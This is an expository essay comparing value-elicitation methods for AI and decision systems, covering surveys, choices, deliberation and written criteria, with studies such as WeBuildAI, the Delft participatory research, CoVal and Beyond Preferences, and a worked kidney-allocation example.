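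Kuhn and colleagues also looked at which values tended to go together in each format, and matched every interviewee to the set of values that fitted best. Eight people kept the same set across formats and nine changed partly. Another 17 moved between sets with no values in common, for example from one about farming and cultural tradition to one about nature's own worth.

Those 17 people may not have changed their minds. The analysis produced three main sets of values for the open questions, three for the ratings and six for the tokens. Some sets existed in only one format, so the people in them had to change sets whatever they thought. The researchers also didn't repeat any format, so there is no way to tell how many people would have changed sets if they had answered the same questions twice.

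The open questions came first because the 22 statements would have suggested values that people might then repeat as their own. But the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the effect of a format from the effect of everything before it. Some interviewees learned from the process. One conservationist said the interview had raised social aspects of grassland that they had never thought about, and that they might now reconsider some of their firm refusals. The token exercise was also limited to statements a person had already strongly endorsed, so it could only narrow the earlier answers.

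All three formats use direct questions, so the study can show that the choice of question matters a great deal, but not how answers compare with choices or behaviour. Its participants all worked with grassland in some way, and people outside the field might have described grassland differently.

### The rules built into a method

Kuhn and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from the economist Arild Vatn, who calls valuation methods *value-articulating institutions*. An institution here is a set of rules, such as who takes part and what counts as an answer. These rules make some values easy to express and others difficult or impossible. *Multimethod valuation of peatland ecosystem services* (Saarikoski, Aapala and colleagues, 2022) describes four kinds of rule, which the hospital could use to compare two of its methods.

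| Rule | Online survey of choices | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|
| In what capacity people take part | As individuals with their own preferences | As citizens judging what the community should do |
| How they take part | They answer alone | They meet and discuss |
| How they express values | They choose, and researchers calculate weights | They give arguments |
| How the method produces a result | Researchers combine the weights | The panel votes or looks for agreement |

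Suppose Ben thinks it is wrong to set any exchange rate between waiting time and other factors. He can explain this to a panel, but the survey only lets him choose one patient or the other. It records his choices correctly but not his objection, and the model will still calculate an exchange rate from those choices.

Usefulness, beauty and nature's own worth came through strongly in all three of Kuhn and colleagues' formats, which suggests that the method does not fully determine the values people express. This agreement is some evidence that people held these values before the interview. But Kuhn and colleagues raise another possible explanation. Conservationists have argued in these terms for decades, so people in the field have ready phrases for them.

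Saarikoski and colleagues compared methods that differ much more. For a debate about peatland in southern Finland, they ran a survey of choices, an exercise in which participants weighted criteria, and citizens' panels, all using the same scenarios and environmental data. Overall, people valued biodiversity highly and peat as fuel less. The researchers also found evidence that people's preferences can change after an informed group discussion. However, such methods usually involve different participants, from a representative sample of the public for a survey to a few dozen citizens for a panel, so their results can differ because of who took part as well as which method was used.

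### The same statements, alone and in a group

Cebrián-Piqueras, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating across individual and deliberative values*, avoided that problem by asking the same 16 people to work alone and then in groups. They did the same kind of grassland work in Gifhorn, and their participants included farmers, conservationists, officials and researchers. Each person arranged 22 statements on a grid from −3 (disagree most) to +3 (agree most), with only a few places at either end. Five groups of three or four then discussed the statements and arranged them together. The statements began with "I value grasslands" when people worked alone and "We value grasslands" when they worked in groups.

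The researchers summarised each set of results as three typical perspectives. They counted a value as important if at least one perspective placed it at +2 or +3. By this measure, 11 values were important when people worked alone, but only seven when they worked in groups, and all seven were among the original 11.

The four missing values were cultural identity, feeling at home, well-being and relaxation, which all concern people's own relationships with the land. The groups kept beauty and care for the land, along with food, clean water and fertile soil, and three statements about nature's right to exist.

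Comments from the discussions suggest some reasons. One participant said that everyone had their own opinion about feeling at home, so the group's position should be "more neutral". Others linked the feeling to their childhood, or said they had grown up in a city. By contrast, nobody challenged nature's right to exist. Cebrián-Piqueras and colleagues think that familiar arguments from conservation had more influence in the groups, where people may have felt they represented their organisations.

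They found no sign that powerful members had forced the change. People's positions shifted more if they trusted the institutions running the process, but the size of the shift was almost unrelated to their impressions of power and influence in the group. However, these are correlations among 16 people, and participants may not notice or report pressure.

Some of the narrowing could have happened without anyone changing their mind. A group must put each statement in one place, so a value that matters greatly to one member and little to the others will end up near the middle. For example, when people worked alone, relaxation was at +2 in one perspective and −1 in another, but it was at +1 in all three group perspectives. It no longer stood out in any of them, though the groups hadn't rejected it.

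The groups also could not add values missing from the 22 statements, whereas Pigmans' weapons panels added to their list. The grassland result therefore shows only what can happen when a group has to agree on a single order for a fixed list, not that deliberation always reduces the range of values.

Finally, nobody repeated the individual task after the discussions. A farmer who agreed to move "feeling at home" towards the middle may have come to care less about it, or may only have thought it didn't belong in a joint statement. The hospital would face the same uncertainty if a patient told an interviewer she wanted to be treated near her family but didn't insist on it when a group decided what "we" value.

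### Writing a rule and training a model

People can better judge a representation of their values if they see what decisions it would lead to. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people do this while working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. At the time, 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations, but sending more food to places with greater need could mean longer drives for volunteers.

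The participants were the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and people from the receiving organisations. Earlier interviews about fairness had supplied most of the factors they would weigh, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation. Of 23 initial participants, 15 completed the whole process:

1. **Comparisons.** Participants chose between two possible recipients 40 to 50 times, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices.
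2. **A written rule.** They gave points to each factor, tried out the resulting rule on a few cases and adjusted it. Afterwards, 13 people answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models.
3. **A choice between the two.** They judged 50 new comparisons. The researchers then showed them graphs of the trained model and the written rule without revealing which was which, together with the cases where the two disagreed with each other or with the participant.

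Ten people decided the trained model represented them better, and five chose their written rule. Complete figures are available for 14 of these 15 people. On average, the trained models predicted 83% of their new answers and the written rules predicted 78%. The trained model was more accurate for ten people and the rule for three, with one tie. For one person, the rule predicted 80% of the answers and the trained model 56%.

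Lee and colleagues avoid drawing general conclusions about accuracy from so few people. Many participants had also retrained their model after writing their rule, so the model had the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking. Writing the rule may also have helped them give clearer answers in the later comparisons. As in the lottery experiment, the accuracy test used further comparisons.

The final choice also tested endorsement. Participants chose after seeing mistakes from both records, whereas people in the lottery experiment chose an agent without seeing its predictions. Letting people see the decisions first may be a better way to ask for endorsement, because they can reject a record for a specific decision they find wrong. The hospital could do the same by showing Ana which patients her model and her stated rule would each select, particularly where the two differ.

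No study for an AI system appears to have used direct questions, choices and deliberation about values with the same people. *WeBuildAI* comes closest. It combined interviews, written rules and comparisons, and held a workshop with five of the participants. But the workshop covered how to combine everyone's models and how much influence each group should have, not which considerations should decide where food goes. In the end, participants gave an average of 46% of the votes to the charity's staff and 11% to donors. The peatland researchers used both choices and deliberation, but in separate studies and not for an AI system.

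### The methods against the four tests

The table combines evidence on the four tests of a value representation from these comparisons and from studies of single methods. The percentages come from different tasks, so a higher figure in one row doesn't mean that method is better. Stability is the least studied of the four, since few researchers have asked the same people the same questions more than once.

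| Method | Coverage | Prediction | Stability | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings | Only listed values, though a list can remind people of ones they would not mention | No detectable help in predicting how people ranked AI answers | Ratings can change when people analyse their reasons | Little evidence |
| Open questions, instructions and interviews | Unlisted values and reasons, but only those that come to mind | 71% of lottery choices from instructions, 78% of food comparisons from written rules | Little evidence | 89.1% felt well represented after making a values card; 5 of 15 preferred their written rule for food donations |
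| Choices between described options | Only the features and options that researchers include | 74% of lottery choices, 76% of heart-transplant comparisons, 83% of food comparisons | People departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on contested kidney pairs | 10 of 15 preferred the model trained on their food comparisons |
| Observed behaviour | Only situations that arose and options people had | Little evidence about later considered judgments | About a third changed a real decision about electric shocks when they faced it again | Twitter users wanted the political posts chosen by engagement less than the most recent ones |
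| Reflection and deliberation | Weapons panels added ten values; grassland groups dropped four | Reflective dialogue raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in judgments of respect | Few long-term checks; 3.6% of health valuations changed straight after a discussion | People endorsed AI-mediated group statements, which can still leave difficult cases open |

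## Ways of combining the methods

No method does well on all four tests, so a hospital that can afford several has reason to use them together. People combine methods for different purposes, and what counts as a good result depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | What the hospital does | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Add values that one method missed | Interviews families, then adds what they mention to its survey | The interviews bring up considerations the survey lacked |
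| Check one record against another | Compares Ana's stated reasons with her choices | The records agree, although each could have gone wrong in its own way |
| Find out what to ask next | Shows Ana a case in which her records support different patients | Her answer explains the conflict and fits her later judgments |

A disagreement between methods can be useful or a sign of error, depending on what the methods are for. If families say in interviews that they want treatment near home, and the survey never mentioned distance, the interviews have added a concern that the survey missed. If Ana says she cares about years of life but her choices follow age, at least one record of her values is wrong. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance whether its methods should measure the same thing.

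Agreement between methods can also mislead. If Ana reads the same one-sided briefing before an interview and a survey, her answers may match only because the briefing influenced both.

### Choices and written reasons

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents about energy policy, and 1,376 people took part. Each divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or generating energy on a large scale in a few places. They could then explain in writing why they had given points to an option.

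*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) used both kinds of answer to estimate how each resident ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) added a way to choose whom to question further. Both papers come from Delft University of Technology.

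Siebert and colleagues rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's principle that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing treats considerations about it as relevant when deciding what to do. In their example, Alice values online privacy but may still share a photo of her conference talk, because recognition matters more to her in that case. But if she never considers privacy, she probably doesn't value it. They conclude that the values behind a considered choice should appear in the reasons a person gives for it.

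This is a strong assumption, because people leave out things they care about, as many PRISM respondents probably did with privacy.

To infer values from choices, the researchers first linked a value to an option if at least 20 of the residents' written reasons for that option mentioned the value. They then compared five ways of ranking a person's values.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Give each value all the points the person gave to options linked to it |
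| Reasons only | Count how often the person's reasons mention each value |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | Start from the choices, and if two values tie, put the one the person mentioned first |
| Reasons over choices | If an unmentioned value ranks above one the person gave as a reason for an option, cut the link between the unmentioned value and that option, then recalculate |
| Reasons compared across options | If the person gives different reasons for two options, and both values are linked to both options, cut each option's link to the reason given only for the other |

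A combined method applied the last three in sequence, starting with the comparison across options and ending with the tie-breakers.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to the municipality taking the lead and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. They explain only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge. In the 2024 paper, all five values are linked to the first option, but only cost-effectiveness and nature to the second.

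| Value | Points from choices | Points after reasons override choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

The tie-breaker then puts leadership first, as the resident's explanation suggests. But cooperation and self-determination now rank above cost-effectiveness and nature, although the resident mentioned none of the four. The rule cuts links only for values that ranked above leadership, not those that tied with it.

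To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read residents' points and reasons, then judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as choices alone. Reasons alone did about as well as the combined method, so adding the choices helped little.

The comparison also put the method that used only choices at a disadvantage. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so that method ranked it first or joint first for every resident, however they divided their points. The evaluators had also read the residents' reasons, which probably favoured methods that used them, and no resident said whether any of the rankings was right. The evaluators agreed with each other on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged (45%), although these were difficult cases because the researchers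 had selected pairs of values on which the methods differed.

### Asking about the conflict

According to Liscio and colleagues, a person's choices and reasons may conflict because the software misread what the person wrote or because the person is inconsistent. A follow-up question can help determine which. In an example from Siebert and colleagues, the system asks, "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" In the later version, the system asks whether it has identified the right values in the person's text. If it has, it can invite the person to reconsider the choice or add a reason.

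Not everyone will answer extra questions, so the system first asks the people whose two rankings differ most. It also uses their corrections to interpret other people's text more accurately.

Liscio and colleagues tested this method on the completed survey, using annotators' existing labels for the residents' reasons instead of new answers. Questioning the people with the largest conflicts first worked no better than questioning people at random. The method tended to pick residents who had written very little. A ranking based on one or two short reasons consists mostly of ties, so it differs greatly from a ranking based on all 100 points. In these cases, a large gap was more likely to mean missing information than a contradiction. If Ana's records conflict, the hospital should therefore check how much she wrote before asking her to explain an inconsistency.

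### Ranking answers, then writing criteria

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger study that combined choices and reasons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about how a chatbot should respond. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, rated criteria for a good response and wrote criteria of their own.

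OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the document, because the ranking model had learned from data related to human preferences.

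OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model examined the rankings and explanations, suggested changes and kept those that improved agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this preference. But a researcher couldn't read every response if many more people took part.

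OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each issue in isolation, for example deciding whether to allow erotica without considering children's safety. It also acknowledges that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate. The study combined choices with direct questions but left out discussion.

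In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) published the criteria from this study and a way to score responses with them. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six prewritten criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add and rate others. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Like the cards in Moral Graph Elicitation, the criteria are written in ordinary language, so people can read and dispute them.

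The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria, and for this prompt it includes neither of these. It is easier to use, but a developer who reads only this version won't learn that participants disagreed about whether to mention religion.

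With the full version, a response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Hitzig and colleagues add up the points and divide by the highest total a response could achieve. The fourth root limits how much a criterion gains from being rated by many people. A criterion that 16 people rate at an average of +5 earns 10 points, which is 5 times the fourth root of 16. A criterion that one person writes and rates at +10 also earns 10 points. With the shorter version, the score is the share of criteria that the response meets.

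To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each prompt had three responses: the one the original participants had ranked highest, a rewrite that incorporated some of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be generally clearer and more helpful.

People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores were better at predicting the group's average ranking, putting pairs of responses in the same order 75% of the time with the full version and 76% with the shorter one. Part of the difference arises because people disagree, so no single score can match them all.

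On the original four responses, agreement with the group's ranking was 61% and 58%. Those responses varied more, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 75%, but they are a reason not to expect agreement that high everywhere.

These results support using written criteria to record what people want, but they don't show that combining methods improved the record. The scores use only the criteria and their ratings, not the original rankings. Ranking the responses first may have helped participants think of criteria, but the study had no group that wrote criteria without ranking responses. It also didn't compare the scores with a model fitted to the rankings alone.

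### Principles from choices, reasons and general statements

Criteria for one prompt don't tell a developer how to handle the next. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces more general principles. It addresses the problem that many principles can explain the same choice. In the paper's example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two chatbot replies politely ask what this means. A rater prefers the longer reply because the shorter one asks the user to rephrase the question in English, which the rater finds dismissive. Software given only the rater's choice might infer that people like detail.

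Their method uses a language model to turn raters' reasons into general principles. It groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the principles that best predict the raters' choices. It also draws principles from PRISM respondents' general statements about how AI should behave. These principles have no choices to predict, so the method keeps the ones around which people's statements cluster most closely. The final list contains five principles from each source.

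Bell and colleagues compared this list with ten principles inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new list for their own use and 10 preferred the other. But when another 50 people rated individual principles, those inferred from choices scored slightly higher on every measure, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Bell and colleagues conclude that people's approval of a list of principles depends on more than their approval of each principle in it. The two lists also suggest a simpler explanation. All ten principles inferred from choices concern clear, detailed and relevant answers, while the new list includes avoiding harm and acting impartially. A person could approve of every inferred principle and still notice that the list omits safety.

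The raters' reasons would also have left out much of it. Only 2.5% of them mentioned safety and 0.7% fairness, compared with 10.7% and 11.5% of the PRISM statements. People who compare ordinary replies from a well-behaved chatbot have little reason to mention harm. The difference is good evidence that general statements can add values missing from choices, even though abstract questions have their own weaknesses.

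The additions also affected how a model behaved. Bell and colleagues trained one model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad responses. The model trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the raters' reasons, because the new list added reasons and general statements at the same time. The two sources also came from different people, so the study doesn't show how to reconcile one person's conflicting answers. Bell and colleagues regard the list only as a proposal that the people it affects should discuss and approve before a developer uses it.

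### Diaries before discussion

A hospital that already uses allocation software could begin with cases that troubled its staff. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, tried this approach with 12 researchers who used language models in their work. For two weeks before a workshop, participants kept a diary of model responses that didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped.

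The participants then met in four small groups, each for about three hours. They shared diary entries and discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which value was at stake. The organisers gave them no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. Each group chose one problem, used pictures as metaphors for how users might respond to it, and designed controls or displays that would help.

One participant had asked for publications about anti-slavery movements and received mostly American material. Another wanted advice on mental health research, and the model suggested that excluding people in crisis would conflict with the study's approach. Participants connected these incidents with values including research integrity, respect and care for people. One group also discussed balancing reliability against sustainability.

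Some participants saw refusing to use the model as a deliberate response to a conflict with their values. The diary and discussion revealed this reason, while a usage log would show only that they had stopped, and they might equally have stopped because they had finished the task.

A diary can include only problems that people notice. A researcher who trusts an invented reference won't record it, and a surgeon may not notice that software ranks some patients too low. Participants also found it hard to connect an incident to a value and then to a practical remedy. The study was small, recruited people through personal networks and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether diaries reveal more than interviews would. It does suggest that the hospital's surgeons could record the recommendations that bother them before they meet, so that their discussion can start from real cases.

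### Ben's three records

Suppose the hospital has questioned Ben in three ways. On a questionnaire, he gives most of his points to waiting time. When he chooses between patients, he usually picks the one who would gain more years of life, though his written reasons mostly mention waiting. He then joins a discussion and meets a patient whose doctor referred her late. Afterwards he says that how long ago a patient's kidneys failed matters, not how long they have been on the list.

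The hospital turns each record into a formula:

- **Questionnaire:** 3 points for each year on the list and 1 for each year of life gained.
- **Choices:** 1 point for each year on the list and 2 for each year of life gained.
- **After discussion:** 3 points for each year since the patient's kidneys failed and 1 for each year of life gained.

Four patients could receive the next kidney.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Patient D |
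|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years on the list | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Years since kidneys failed | 9 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Years of life gained | 5 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Score from questionnaire | **32** | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| Score from choices | 19 | **38** | 17 | 30 |
| Score after discussion | 32 | 24 | **43** | 33 |
| Average score | 27.7 | 28.7 | 25.3 | **31.0** |

The hospital's rule for resolving conflicts now decides who gets the kidney.

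| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the questionnaire | Patient A |
| Follow the choices | Patient B |
| Follow the view after discussion | Patient C |
| Average the three records | Patient D |
| Average them, but count choices twice | Patient B |
| Put the reasons Ben wrote above his choices, as in the Delft studies | Patient A, if this restores the questionnaire's weights |
| Recommend a patient only if all three records agree | No recommendation |
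| Ask Ben about the conflict | Depends on his answer |

Averaging picks patient D, whom none of Ben's records ranks first. This could be a fair compromise, since D comes second in all three, but the records may not deserve equal weight. If the hospital gives Ben's choices double weight, B beats D by 31 points to 30.75. The result also depends on each formula's scale, and there is no natural way to set that scale. In a model fitted to pairwise choices, for example, larger weights may just reflect more consistent choices.

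Another approach is to remain uncertain about which record is right. In an example from *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), one method infers from language that Alice wants toast, while another infers from her choices that she wants cake. The paper proposes keeping a range of possible preferences, including some between the two, so that an AI system can look for more information. This helps if the hospital's software can question Ben or leave the decision to a surgeon. If the software has to act immediately and treats his three records as equally likely to be right, choosing the patient with the highest expected score selects patient D, as averaging does.

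So the hospital asks Ben to compare A and C. He explains that by "waiting time" he had always meant how long someone had been ill, and that he hadn't known some patients join the list years after they get sick. His questionnaire answer and his later view therefore don't conflict, because the questionnaire had recorded time on the list, not time ill.

Ben might explain his choices by saying that he won't give a kidney to someone who would gain very little from it. If he sets the minimum gain at six years, A is no longer eligible and his revised view supports C. Or he might admit that he had looked mainly at years of life because each profile listed them first. The hospital could test this by repeating some pairs with the features in a different order. If he then gives waiting time more weight, his earlier choices partly reflected the layout.

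### Which record should prevail

The best argument for following Ben's view after discussion is that he has learned something relevant. If the hospital followed his questionnaire instead, it would apply a rule whose effects he had misunderstood. Scheffler's principle also supports giving weight to the reasons Ben recognises when he deliberates. But people can argue fluently for answers they never gave, as the experiment with reversed survey answers showed. Whoever runs the discussion can also influence its outcome. Ben's new view deserves priority if he still holds it some weeks later and applies his new reason consistently to other patients.

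Observed choices deserve more weight when people can state a value without giving anything up. It is easy to say that waiting time matters most until this means giving up many years of another patient's life. In the lottery experiment, choices also predicted further choices slightly better than written instructions did. But predicting Ben's choices accurately doesn't show which of them he would defend. His survey choices also give little reason to favour behaviour, because no patient gained or lost a kidney through them.

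Keeping the conflict on record means the hospital doesn't have to treat either side as correct. Later readers can see that Ben's answers changed after the discussion, and the hospital can change its rule without questioning everyone again. The record also shows which cases need a human decision. The weakness of this approach is that a kidney must go to a patient quickly, even if Ben is still undecided. If the hospital leaves every conflict unresolved, the surgeon on duty has to choose the patient.

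No single order of priority seems right for every part of a record. People can often name the considerations that matter to them but have trouble saying how much of one they would trade for another. The hospital could therefore use Ben's considered reasons to decide which features count, use his choices to estimate each feature's weight, and ask him about cases where he rejects the result. This approach fits much of the evidence from single methods, but none of the studies of combined methods has tested it.

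Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, argues in *Why we need a theory of human values* that choosing between the methods when they disagree requires a theory of what human values are. The methods roughly agree in everyday life, because people who regret something usually say so and try to avoid it next time. Armstrong compares this to a town whose only weather is bright sunshine and snowstorms, where temperature, wind and air pressure are so closely linked that you can infer the others from any one of them. That stops working once the town has other kinds of weather. Similarly, an AI system could put people in situations so unusual that their choices, their statements and their later regret conflict, and choosing between the methods would then require a further method.

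Suppose the hospital's software could hold back a kidney today because it predicted a much better match next week. Ben has rated waiting time, chosen between patients who were both present, and discussed late referrals. None of this clearly applies to a patient who hasn't arrived yet, and no earlier decisions show whether his ratings, choices or discussion would be the best guide.

Armstrong's argument gives the hospital a reason to be most careful where its software would do something new. But the hospital doesn't therefore need a complete theory before using several methods. It can restrict the software to familiar kinds of case, go back to respondents when a new kind appears, and let people decide those cases in the meantime. A much more powerful AI system that changed many parts of life at once would leave less time for these steps.

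### Cost, order and the designer's choices

Each additional method requires more time and effort from participants, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Only 876 of the 1,376 Dutch residents wrote a reason for any of their choices, so a method that depends on reasons has no data for more than a third of them. If people with less education or less free time write fewer reasons, prioritizing reasons also reduces their influence. The diary study required two weeks of notes and about three hours of discussion. Arzberger and colleagues warn that such work can shift responsibility for an AI system's faults from its developers to its users, and say that participation should be optional.

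The order of the tasks can change the result. Participants in the OpenAI study ranked responses before they considered any criteria, so some may have looked for criteria that justified their ranking. Hitzig and colleagues note that the prewritten criteria may also have anchored people's answers. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking open questions before it shows any list of criteria. It can also give half the respondents the choices first and the other half the questions first. If the two groups answer differently, the order has affected their answers, though the hospital still won't know which answers are better.

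Designers also make many small decisions that respondents never see. The Delft researchers used five of the 18 values that annotators had found. They tried two sequences for the combined method and kept the one that matched their evaluators better. The starting links between values and options differ between their two papers. The 2022 paper links cooperation to large-scale energy generation, although only 17 written reasons mentioned it, below the stated minimum of 20. The researchers removed this link in the 2024 paper, which also reports a smaller advantage over choices alone, 2.64 instead of 3.31, though other changes may have contributed.

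For the resident who wanted somebody to take charge, cooperation ranks joint last with this link and joint second without it. The link gives cooperation an extra 40 points, but this lifts it above leadership, and the rule then removes the link between cooperation and the resident's preferred option.

The hospital has to make such decisions, but it can make them before it sees anyone's answers, and it can publish them. It can also run its software under several rules and report how often they select different patients. If A, B, C and D would each get the kidney under some reasonable rule, the hospital shouldn't tell the three who don't get it that they were turned down because of the public's values.
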